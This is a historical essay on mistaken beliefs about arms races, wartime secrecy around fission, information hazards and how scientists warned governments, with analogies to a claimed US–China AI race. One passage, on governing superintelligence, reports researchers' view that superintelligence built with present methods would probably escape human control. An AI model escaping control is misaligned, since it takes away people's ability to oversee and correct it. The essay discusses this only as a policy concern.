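The Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. On 7 November a panel of experts gave President Eisenhower a secret report, which became known as the Gaither Report after the panel's chairman, Rowan Gaither. He was a lawyer who had helped to found RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. Eisenhower had asked the panel about civil defence, but it also warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It urged him to raise the number of planned intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600.

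In 1958, according to Daniel Ellsberg, who joined RAND soon afterwards, the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961 and thousands later in the 1960s. They thought it might have several hundred by 1959 if it made a crash effort.

Soviet leaders had decided against mass production of their first missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeats Ellsberg's statement that the National Intelligence Estimate of 1961 found four missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives 10 to 25 launchers, which is still a small fraction of the forecast.

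The truth was harder to discover than in the German case, because a few missiles are easier to hide than a uranium industry. American spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 but covered too little of it to rule out hidden launchers. Satellites began to cover the rest in August 1960. The Army and the Navy had disagreed with the high forecasts from the start, but according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the government sidelined their dissent and kept the true state of Soviet forces secret for years. The American build-up continued after the missile gap had disappeared, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 missiles of a single type, the Minuteman.

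### Germ weapons

German agents infected the Allies' horses and mules during the First World War. In 1934 the British journalist Henry Wickham Steed published documents that he said showed Germans testing how bacteria would spread through the Paris Métro. The documents alarmed officials in London, though historians have doubted that they were genuine.

Frederick Banting, the Canadian doctor who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of insulin, warned the head of Canada's National Research Council in 1937 that an enemy might use disease as a weapon. In the winter of 1939–40 he went to London to press for research into such weapons. The Canadian government was slow to pay, so he started work in Canada in 1940 with money from private donors. Britain set up a biological warfare group that year at Porton Down, its chemical warfare station. Banting died in an air crash in February 1941, on his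 way back to Britain.

In the United States, Stimson asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice in the autumn of 1941. Its committee of biologists, under the bacteriologist Edwin Fred, reported in February 1942 that germ warfare was feasible. The committee assumed that some country at war would use any method that seemed to offer an advantage, and concluded that the only logical course was to study germ warfare from every angle and prepare against it. Roosevelt approved a programme that spring, and the Army opened a research centre at Camp Detrick in Maryland the following year. The three allies shared their results and worked on weapons for retaliation as well as on vaccines.

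Germany had no offensive biological weapons programme of any size, and Hitler had forbidden one. Allied investigators established this only near the end of the war, when they reached German laboratories and interviewed the scientists. Japan had a large programme, and from 1940 its forces spread disease in Chinese cities. Chinese officials reported the attacks to Allied governments during the war. The assumption that an enemy would use germs was therefore correct, but that enemy was Japan rather than Germany. At the time, there was better evidence about Japan than about Germany.

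Soviet leaders later made the same mistake about the United States. President Nixon ended the American germ-weapon programme in 1969, and most countries soon agreed to a treaty banning such weapons. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest germ-weapon programme in history.

### Were the sprints needless?

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, used the atomic bomb and the missile gap to argue that mistaken beliefs about races with rivals had caused needless sprints. By a sprint he meant a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took 0.4 per cent of American national income in its peak year.

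1. Leading experts believed that they were in a race with a totalitarian enemy.
2. The enemy had considered a sprint and decided against it.
3. The United States would not have sprinted unless experts had pressed for it and then done the work.
4. The main effect of their efforts was therefore to bring the danger forward, perhaps by a decade for the bomb and five years for the missiles.

He feared that AI researchers might one day make the same mistake about a rival's AI.

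Walker's history supports the third step. He finds it hard to imagine the United States investing so much in such a futuristic weapon without the German project and credible reports of it. He finds it just as hard to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the Manhattan Project and Hiroshima.

The second step is weak because of its timing. Roosevelt approved a large programme in October 1941, when the German army still controlled its uranium project and Berlin had made no decision for a spy to report. The argument is much stronger for 1943 and 1944, when Berlin had already made its decision and the British had inferred it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concedes this in its own version of the argument, which calls the scientists "surely right" to lead the rush to build a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. The decade in the fourth step is also a guess. British scientists had independently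 concluded that a bomb was feasible, and someone might well have built one soon after the war.

Critics of Belfield also objected that he had chosen two cases that fitted. He agreed that they established no pattern, and said that he had meant them as a cautionary tale. Other cases show that governments have made mistakes in both directions:

| Who believed it | Belief | What was true |
|---|---|---|
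| United States and Britain, 1939–44 | Germany may build an atomic bomb first | Germany had a small project and made no full effort |
| Canada, Britain and the United States, 1937–45 | Germany is preparing germ weapons | Germany had no sizeable offensive programme, but Japan did |
| United States, 1945–49 | The Soviet Union will have no atomic bomb until about 1953 | The first Soviet test came in August 1949 |
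| United States, mid-1950s | The Soviet Union will soon have hundreds of long-range bombers | It built only 93 of the main type |
| United States, 1957–61 | The Soviet Union will have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by 1961 | It had between 4 and 25 |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | The United States will keep a secret germ-weapon programme | The United States had ended its programme |

The historian Houghton points out that American intelligence correctly assessed the German programme in 1944 (first row), then misjudged the Soviet one by almost four years (third row). Some races were real. Soviet physicists were already studying a hydrogen bomb when President Truman decided in January 1950 to press ahead with the American one. Six selected cases cannot show whether governments more often overestimate or underestimate their rivals, but they do show that a belief that a rival is close is unreliable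 enough to need checking, as is a confident belief that none is.

### What the insurance is worth

The most serious reply to Belfield is that the possibility of a race can justify action even when a race is unlikely. A Nazi monopoly on the atomic bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of it could justify a large programme, much as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

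Popp, de Klerk and Reed used costs and staff numbers from the Manhattan Project to work out whether Germany could have built an atomic bomb. They found that a uranium bomb was out of reach. A few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, but only if Germany had begun an aggressive, coordinated effort by about the middle of 1940, and even then the chance of success was small. So a German bomb was still possible when Szilard in 1939 and Frisch and Peierls in early 1940 called for precautions against one. By 1943 it was too late for Germany to build one, although nobody yet had the figures to show that.

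Unlike a house owner's policy, a weapons programme can cause the kind of disaster that it insures against. It may start a race, or produce a weapon that others then copy or steal. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the rival will build the weapon first if a country holds back. Let L be the harm if it does, and s the share of that harm that the country's own programme would prevent. The programme costs c. If the rival was not building after all, the programme may start a race that would not otherwise have happened, with probability r and harm R. Building is worthwhile if

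p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × r × R

In this example, L is 100 units of harm, s is one half, c is 1, r is one half and R is 20. The numbers are invented, and the unit is arbitrary.

| Probability that the rival would be first (p) | Net benefit of building, ignoring the race | Net benefit, counting the race |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +1.5 | −8 |
| 10% | +4 | −5 |
| 20% | +9 | +1 |
| 50% | +24 | +19 |

If the formula leaves out the harm of starting a race, building is worthwhile whenever the probability that the rival is building exceeds 2 per cent. Including that harm raises the threshold to about 18 per cent. The formula is still biased towards building, since it assumes that a second programme does no extra harm when the rival already has one.

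The result depends heavily on how much worse a rival's monopoly would be than a race. If L is 1,000, a rival's monopoly is fifty times as bad as a race, and the threshold falls back to about 2 per cent. Many of the refugees of 1939 would have judged a Nazi bomb in roughly those terms, and on those numbers their insurance was reasonable.

Checking first is usually better than either building or waiting. With the original numbers and p at 20 per cent, building at once is worth 1 unit. Suppose a check uses up half a unit and reveals for certain whether the rival is building. A government that checks, and builds only if the rival is building, gains 9.3 units on average. Real checks are slower and less certain, and the delay may be harmful if the rival is building. A government can avoid some of the delay by starting cheap research while it checks and leaving the factories until later.

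### The claimed race with China

American officials often describe AI as a race with China. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to be first to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*.

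In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI across industry, science and public services. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build general intelligence. None of this is evidence of a state programme to reach superintelligence first. American scientists overlooked the difference between a national ambition and an all-out effort when they assessed Germany, which had a project but was not making an all-out effort to complete it. China's published plans also don't prove that it has no superintelligence programme, because a government could keep one secret.

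Claims about who is ahead are equally hard to check. In 2022, before the present generation of models, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists dismissed the "frothier warnings" of an AI gap in China's favour. It pointed out that the United States and its allies dominated the supply of advanced chips, the most influential research and the pool of talent, and that more than 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in America stayed there. On one public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from about 9 per cent in January 2024 to under 2 per cent in February 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Votes on everyday questions may not reveal a wider gap on difficult tasks, and they cover only the models that companies have released.

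A small gap shows that a rival could catch up, but the rival may be close because it learns from the leader. Secrets stolen from the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb quickly, so the American programme sped up the Soviet one. Outsiders can also easily misjudge the leader's position. The AI researcher Missy Cummings has argued that countries can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match something that does not exist.

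Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine what would happen if the American government raced to build advanced AI and tried to control its development worldwide. They trace this scenario to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high, and would prefer an international halt. They list how to measure the American lead as an open research question. Supporters of a national project need the answer most, because their plan depends on having and keeping a lead.

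Much of this argument is about whether anyone can control superintelligence, as the calculation above helps to show. Suppose that a race to superintelligence would do as much harm as a Chinese monopoly on it, so that R and L are both 100. The United States should then build only if the chance of China building it first exceeds 51 per cent. Barnett and Scher expect that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably escape control, whoever built it. On that view, an American victory would prevent little of the harm. If it prevented only a tenth, the threshold would rise to 85 per cent. Someone who expects superintelligence to obey its makers will put s much higher and R much lower, and may reasonably want to race on weaker evidence about China. Two advisers who agree about what Beijing is doing can therefore still give opposite advice.

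### How to check a race belief

A researcher who tells a government that a rival is developing a dangerous technology should give separate evidence for what the rival wants, what it is doing and how soon it could finish. It was true in 1939 that German scientists had told their army about fission, but Compton was only guessing when he said Germany would have bombs in 1943.

The government then needs intelligence from people who gain nothing from the answer. They can start by looking for the things a full effort would need. For a wartime uranium bomb, these were factories, enormous amounts of electricity and the time of the best physicists. For frontier AI, they include advanced chips, power for data centres, government budgets and leading researchers, who may suddenly stop publishing. A rival that could train its models in ordinary commercial data centres would show fewer of these signs.

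Groves was right that failing to find a programme does not prove that there is none, but it should lower the probability that one exists. Suppose he began with an even chance that Germany was making a full effort, and that a thorough search would detect such an effort four times out of five. One search that found nothing would reduce the chance to about 17 per cent, and a second, independent one to about 4 per cent. If two agencies rely on the same informant, their searches are not independent, and the second should not lower the estimate this much.

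Dissent should go into the same document as the main forecast, with its own numbers and reasons. The Army and Navy estimates of Soviet missiles would have been useful to anyone deciding how many missiles to build, but only if seen next to the Air Force's. Noting who benefits from each estimate also helps. The Air Force wanted missiles and bombers, and the Army and Navy were competing with it for money, so both sides had something to gain from their estimates.

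Finally, the government should set a date to check again, and decide in advance what it would do if the rival turned out not to be racing. The German army applied this kind of test in December 1941, when it asked which projects would produce results within nine months and gave up the uranium work. In late 1943 Groves set up a group to gather intelligence on Germany, but the American programme's future did not depend on its findings.

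## Deciding whether to publish, keep silent or warn in private

Evidence about a danger can help the people who would cause it as well as those who would prevent it. A researcher with such evidence can publish it, keep silent, or tell one government in private.

Publication lets other scientists check the claim and lets anyone act on it. In 1974 molecular biologists asked for a pause in gene-splicing experiments in an open letter, because the pause depended on other biologists stopping their experiments. Without publication, fewer people can catch a mistake. In 1942 Teller realised that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air or the sea and burn the whole world. He and his colleagues calculated that this could not happen, and they were right. But Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation got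 less scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper.

Scientists who keep silent withhold the knowledge from people who would misuse it, but only until those people discover it themselves. A private warning gives only one government time to prepare. Frisch and Peierls warned privately in 1940, sending their memorandum to British officials rather than to a journal. But a private warning may not stay private. By the end of 1941, findings from the work that began with their memorandum had reached both Washington and Moscow.

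### Szilard's secrecy campaign

Szilard had the idea of a neutron chain reaction in London in 1933. He applied for a patent in 1934 and asked the British government to keep it secret. The government would do so only if he gave the patent to one of its offices, so in 1936 he assigned it to the Admiralty. In effect, the patent covered what would follow if some element gave off more than one neutron for each neutron that hit it. It did not describe fission, which nobody had yet discovered.

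In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace that Szilard hoped the patent would interest the officials who examined military patents in funding research, and that he did not expect patent law to stop the Germans. The officials were not interested. In December 1938, after years of trying the wrong elements, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard about fission and cancelled the withdrawal.

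In 1935 Szilard suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that scientists should show dangerous results only to nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Weart reconstructed his campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). He found that leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from the patent, and considered secrecy alien to science. They were right that the version of the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work.

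After the discovery of fission, Szilard was no longer alone in considering a chain reaction. Ord writes that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of one within about a week. Szilard got word to Fermi that they should keep the matter secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" and explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, answered that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

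On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that perhaps nobody should publish on the subject. He did not yet ask for anything, but promised to send a cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, describing his own experiments without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, and the Paris group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea. On 18 March *Nature* published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

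Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing. They and their colleagues sent two papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Teller then met Fermi and argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but accepted the majority's view and arranged for the journal to delay publication.

After news of the French paper, Fermi changed his mind and favoured publishing, because he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because the French had not said how many neutrons each fission releases, and a chain reaction depends on that number. He also expected the French to agree to withhold their results, since otherwise the Americans would be reading French results while the French saw none of theirs.

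On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, cabled Paris with a plan that he and Szilard had drafted. Scientists would send their papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Leading British physicists promised support, Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its results.

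The French answered that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press had already reported neutrons from uranium. Those reports described neutrons that come out seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained the difference, and Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish.

Weart gives several reasons for the refusal. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group expected somebody to break the pact and take the credit, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia laboratory, and they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

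On 22 April *Nature* published the Paris group's estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. Weart thinks the paper also prompted the two letters from German scientists to their authorities. Ord dates the secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, but if Popp and de Klerk's date of 24 April is right, the April paper can hardly explain the meeting, because somebody would have had to read it, write to the education ministry and wait for officials to gather their experts in two days. The March paper would then be the more likely cause.

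### The Americans censor themselves

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission when war broke out in September 1939, but American scientists kept publishing. The official American history of the bomb, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, credits the early attempts at secrecy mainly to a small group of foreign-born physicists. Their American-born colleagues were not used to thinking of their science as a military matter.

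Szilard suggested to Briggs that young physicists who withheld a paper should get extra pay, since they had not yet made a reputation and so lost the most by not publishing. Nothing came of the suggestion. In February 1940 he finished a paper on how to build a graphite reactor and asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing it. Einstein let the White House know that the paper would appear unless somebody stopped it.

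That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a graphite reactor could work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, took Szilard's side, and Fermi kept the figure secret. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element that could also split. The element was plutonium, and Turner did not realise that it offered the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard persuaded him to hold the paper back.

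On 15 June two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had seen no connection with bombs. Other physicists, some of them from Britain, protested, and this helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to complete what Szilard had started. Breit, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. His reviewers circulated the papers by post, released the harmless ones and withheld the rest. He expected the journals to print those later, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks this voluntary system covered all American work on fission, without any government involvement.

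### Whether the secrecy helped

Katja Grace studied whether Szilard's campaign had reduced the danger. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report* (2015), the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. His other efforts were more successful and probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. But Germany was so far behind for other reasons that the delay may have made little difference.

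Ord gives Szilard more credit. He thinks silence about graphite probably forced the Germans to rely on heavy water, a scarce alternative for slowing neutrons, and that Turner's paper, if published, would have moved other countries towards plutonium bombs.

However, some of the evidence Ord reports points the other way. Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. Physicists in Germany worked out the plutonium route in July 1940, so withholding Turner's paper can have gained only about two months there. It may have gained more time against the Soviet Union, which learned of plutonium from its spies in 1943. Grace's more modest verdict fits these facts better. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) found that the possibility of a bomb was already common knowledge in 1939, which limited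 what anyone could hide.

Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard's campaign had modest success at the time but got physicists used to reviewing papers for security. Civilian officials, and then the Army, took over the review system. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary, but most of the secrecy outlived the war.

The campaign also shows how a single dissenter can end a voluntary silence. Suppose ten laboratories know a secret and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The decision therefore tends to fall to whoever is most optimistic about publishing, even if everyone means well and most would rather wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that the people who could act should vote, or go by the median of their estimates.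 Fermi followed the majority in such a vote, but Joliot-Curie had no part in it.

### The graphite story

The best-known argument for the campaign is that Fermi's unpublished figure would have corrected a German mistake. In 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured how far neutrons travel through graphite before being absorbed. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work, gives his result as about 35 cm, whereas the correct value was about 50 cm. The Germans gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which came mainly from a single Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

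More recent research disputes the older account, which Ord follows, that Bothe simply mismeasured graphite. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) argues that he was right about the graphite available to him. German manufacturers made theirs from coal, which left in more boron, a strong neutron absorber. American manufacturers could use petroleum coke, which is much purer. Bothe and Fermi also both used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so neither man's figures are reliable as they stand. EPJ, a publisher of physics journals, summarised the conclusion as a rational response to material constraints.

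Fermi's figure might still have helped the Germans. A much lower American value would have suggested that impurities were the problem and that purer graphite was worth finding. But they would then have needed a large amount of it, which a project with fewer than 100 staff was unlikely to obtain. Ord puts American use at about 2,000 tonnes. The secrecy probably kept Germany from pursuing graphite, though Germany was unlikely to have got far with it.

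### What silence gives away

Georgy Flyorov was a young Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped to discover that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, while he was serving in the air force, he visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response. He also noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. (Ord dates the Soviet inference from missing names to 1940, but Flyorov's letter belongs to 1942.)

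Flyorov's letter to Stalin probably mattered much less than espionage. Soviet intelligence learned of the MAUD Committee's findings in the autumn of 1941, and Ord names John Cairncross, a British civil servant, as the man who passed on a summary. The findings included the approximate size of a bomb, a way to separate the uranium and a date by which a bomb could be ready. Flyorov had only an inference from gaps in a journal. In September 1942 the Soviet government ordered research to resume, but it isn't certain that Stalin ever read the letter. At most, it may have made the spies' reports easier to believe, because a Soviet physicist had reached a similar conclusion without seeing them.

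Removing information can draw attention to it. The American government released the Smyth Report in August 1945 to define what scientists could discuss. The first version mistakenly mentioned reactor poisoning, in which a by-product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the mention from the next version. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, found the omission and realised that the problem was important.

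The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb could be built. Until then, a government that started a programme risked spending a fortune on something impossible. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately after the bombing.

### Information hazards

In a 2011 paper, Bostrom gave this problem its usual name, "information hazard", which he defined as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and mistakes.

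Bostrom distinguished several kinds of information hazard. Specific data can be dangerous, as Fermi's figure for carbon might have been. A general idea, such as Turner's, can be dangerous even without data. Drawing attention to information that is already published can also create what he called an attention hazard, because a person with bad intentions may not know which published facts matter.

In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in a memorandum to a colleague that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies kept saying in public how easy they were to make. That year the group began a small biological programme in Afghanistan, which the American-led invasion cut short in late 2001. Investigators found no sign that it had produced a usable weapon. The memorandum was on a computer that an American reporter acquired in Kabul after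 the Taliban government fell.

One memorandum is weak evidence of what started a programme. Al-Zawahiri, a trained surgeon, had probably already heard of germ weapons, and a Japanese sect had attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995. Public alarm also led to funding for vaccines and disease surveillance, which a government that kept silent might not have provided. But the memorandum does show that he was attracted by the claim that such weapons were easy to make. Ministers need to hear that claim to judge the threat, but it doesn't have to be broadcast on television.

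### Whether warnings about AI sped it up

People who warned about superintelligence may have caused an attention hazard of their own. Their warnings may have persuaded ambitious people that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, and led some of them to try to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made this charge in February 2023 about Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic of those giving warnings. He wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

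| Laboratory | Founded | Link to warnings about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Its co-founder Shane Legg had written about superintelligence and its dangers. He and Demis Hassabis met their first big investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute |
| Google Brain | 2011 | None known |
| Facebook AI Research | 2013 | None known, and its first head, LeCun, rejects the fear |
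| OpenAI | 2015 | Altman and Elon Musk had both warned publicly that such AI might threaten humanity |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Jaan Tallinn, who came to the subject through Yudkowsky's essays, led its first large funding round |

The evidence is best for OpenAI. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in Musk's lawsuit against the company, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so he thought it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned in much the same way about Germany.

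Founders' accounts of why they started their companies warrant some caution. A company looks better if it says it was founded for safety rather than profit, and Altman was replying to a critic when he credited Yudkowsky.

The rival explanation is that commercial interest would have been enough to drive AI development even if nobody had feared superintelligence. In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind then bid for their tiny company, and Google won. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in today's language models, as a better way to translate text.

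Commercial interest explains why large companies invested in neural networks, but it does much less to explain why investors in 2010 backed a start-up that aimed at general intelligence and had no product. OpenAI may also have changed when the commercial race began. It released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Google had a comparable system that was not open to the public, and Google then hurried to catch up. If OpenAI would not have existed without the warnings, then the warnings probably brought the race forward, perhaps by a year or several. This is a guess, because nobody has measured the effect. The same warnings also drew people into AI safety research, so a fair account would have to weigh both effects.

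Most of these warnings were arguments, but someone who finds a technical method that would make dangerous AI easier to build has a problem more like Turner's. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine whether the American government could classify such research, as it classifies nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act. They expect the courts to treat a ban on publishing such AI research as a prior restraint (censorship before publication), which American law presumes unconstitutional. To defend the ban, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

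Researchers who choose not to publish face no such legal barrier, and AI companies already withhold much of their research to protect their business. But a company can still use a method it keeps from its competitors, and it may also withhold safety evidence that outsiders need. Commercial secrecy is therefore a poor substitute for Breit's committee, which had no product to sell.

### Questions to ask before speaking

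A scientist deciding whether to publish should first find out who else knows, or soon will. In early 1939 several people thought of the chain reaction within a week, so silence could gain little time unless they all agreed to it. Anyone who wants such an agreement should ask for it at once, say exactly what the others should do, and send the request through somebody they trust. Szilard's letter of 2 February did none of these things. The cable of 31 March was specific, but it arrived after the French had published.

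Scientists considering a warning should then ask who would learn something new from it. A paper or speech meant for scientists and ministers can reach other people too. Al-Qaeda heard the public alarm about germ weapons, and investors heard the warnings about AI. German scientists had discovered fission, so they already knew that uranium can split, but they might have learned something from a report that pure graphite works in a reactor. Withdrawing a paper that has already appeared may only draw attention to what it says.

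The decision also depends on what readers could do with the knowledge. A wartime government needed vast factories to turn the physics of 1940 into a bomb, so the secret was useful to only a few countries. A small group could use a recipe for a germ weapon, and anyone with enough chips could use a better way to train AI. In such cases a scientist can often describe the harm without explaining how to cause it. The non-technical part of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum was enough for an official to understand the danger.

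## Choosing whom to warn and what to ask for

A scientist who decides to warn a government in private still has to choose who will carry the warning, which official should get it, what evidence to enclose, what to ask for and when to send it. Szilard and his friends made these choices by trial and error in 1939 and took nearly seven months to reach the President.

### The Navy and the Belgians

In March 1939, soon after the Columbia physicists had found that fission releases neutrons, Wigner told them that they could not take responsibility for the matter alone and must inform the government. They approached the Navy. Szilard, in *The Intellectual Migration*, a memoir he recorded on tape, remembered Wigner offering to telephone Charles Edison, the assistant secretary. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, credits Pegram with the call. Pegram also wrote a letter introducing Fermi,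 in which he explained that uranium might release a million times as much energy per pound as any known explosive, but that he thought the probabilities were against it.

Fermi gave a naval committee a cautious account of the physics. The Navy expressed interest and asked him to keep it informed. Ross Gunn, a Navy adviser who had attended, telephoned Tuve to ask who this man Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. When Szilard asked Gunn for money in July, Gunn replied that the Navy had almost no way to support such research.

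Fermi had won a Nobel Prize and knew the physics as well as anyone, but he was an Italian citizen whose name meant little to naval officers, and his letter of introduction said the idea would probably fail. He also does not seem to have asked the officers for anything in particular, so they could agree with everything he said and still do nothing.

By July Szilard's calculations favoured a reactor of graphite and uranium, and he began to worry about the Belgian Congo, the most important source of uranium ore. He and Wigner wanted to warn Belgium not to sell the ore to Germany. Einstein knew the Queen of the Belgians, so on 16 July Wigner drove Szilard to see him on Long Island, where he was on holiday.

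Einstein had not thought of a chain reaction but saw at once what it meant. He was reluctant to write to the Queen but offered to write to a Belgian minister he knew. In HistoryNet's account, they settled on the ambassador instead. Wigner said they should not approach a foreign government without giving the State Department a chance to stop them. They agreed to send the department a copy and to post the letter if they heard nothing within two weeks. Einstein then dictated a draft in German.

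The message to the Belgians was better than Fermi's because it gave them a specific action they could take and did not require anyone to build anything. But it was not needed. In May, Henry Tizard, who chaired the British government's committee on the science of air warfare, had already spoken to the head of the company that owned the Congo mine. In 1940 the company shipped more than 1,000 tons of rich ore to New York, and the Manhattan Project later bought it.

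### Finding a messenger

Szilard was uneasy about the plan and wanted to consult somebody who knew how to deal with governments. Gustav Stolper, a refugee economist in New York who had sat in the German parliament, sent him to Alexander Sachs. Sachs worked as an economist at the Lehman Corporation, an investment company, and advised Roosevelt unofficially. He told Szilard that approaching government departments was pointless, and offered to personally deliver a letter to the President if Einstein would write one.

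Szilard kept looking for someone more eminent. He suggested the financier Bernard Baruch, the physicist Karl Compton and the aviator Charles Lindbergh, and Einstein wrote Lindbergh a letter of introduction. Lindbergh did not reply, and in September he made a radio broadcast urging Americans to stay out of the war. The remaining choice was Sachs, who was much less famous but could get an appointment.

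Accounts of the drafting differ. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) says that Szilard worked from Einstein's Belgian draft and returned to Long Island on 30 July, with Teller driving. Szilard remembered discussing the letter's contents with Einstein, then sending him a short version and a long one because he didn't know how much a President would read. Einstein preferred the long one. Teller told the Academy of Achievement that Szilard took a letter out of his pocket on 2 August, and that Einstein read it over tea and signed it.

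Szilard's version fits the documents better. In a covering note to Sachs dated 15 August 1939, he wrote that Einstein had sent him the letter to pass on. Einstein's biographer Walter Isaacson, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also thinks Einstein helped to write and revise it. Szilard most likely wrote the bulk of the letter, starting from a draft Einstein had dictated for a different reader.

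### What Einstein asked for

The letter is two pages long. After the passage about chain reactions and a bomb that might destroy a port, Einstein told Roosevelt that the United States had only poor uranium ore and that the best source was the Congo. He then suggested that the President choose someone he trusted, perhaps in an unofficial capacity, to keep in touch with the physicists. This person would have two tasks:

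- to keep government departments informed and recommend what they should do, above all to secure a supply of ore
- to speed up the experiments, which university budgets were holding back, by raising money from private donors and perhaps by getting help from industrial laboratories.

Einstein did not ask Roosevelt to build an atomic bomb, though many people believe he did. The museum's introduction to *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, for example, says the refugees persuaded him to urge a programme similar to a German one. Einstein did not directly ask for government money either. The Library of Congress' *Einstein's Fateful Letter* calls his request for funds "somewhat backhand". Szilard said they wanted only the government's blessing, which would help them raise money from foundations.

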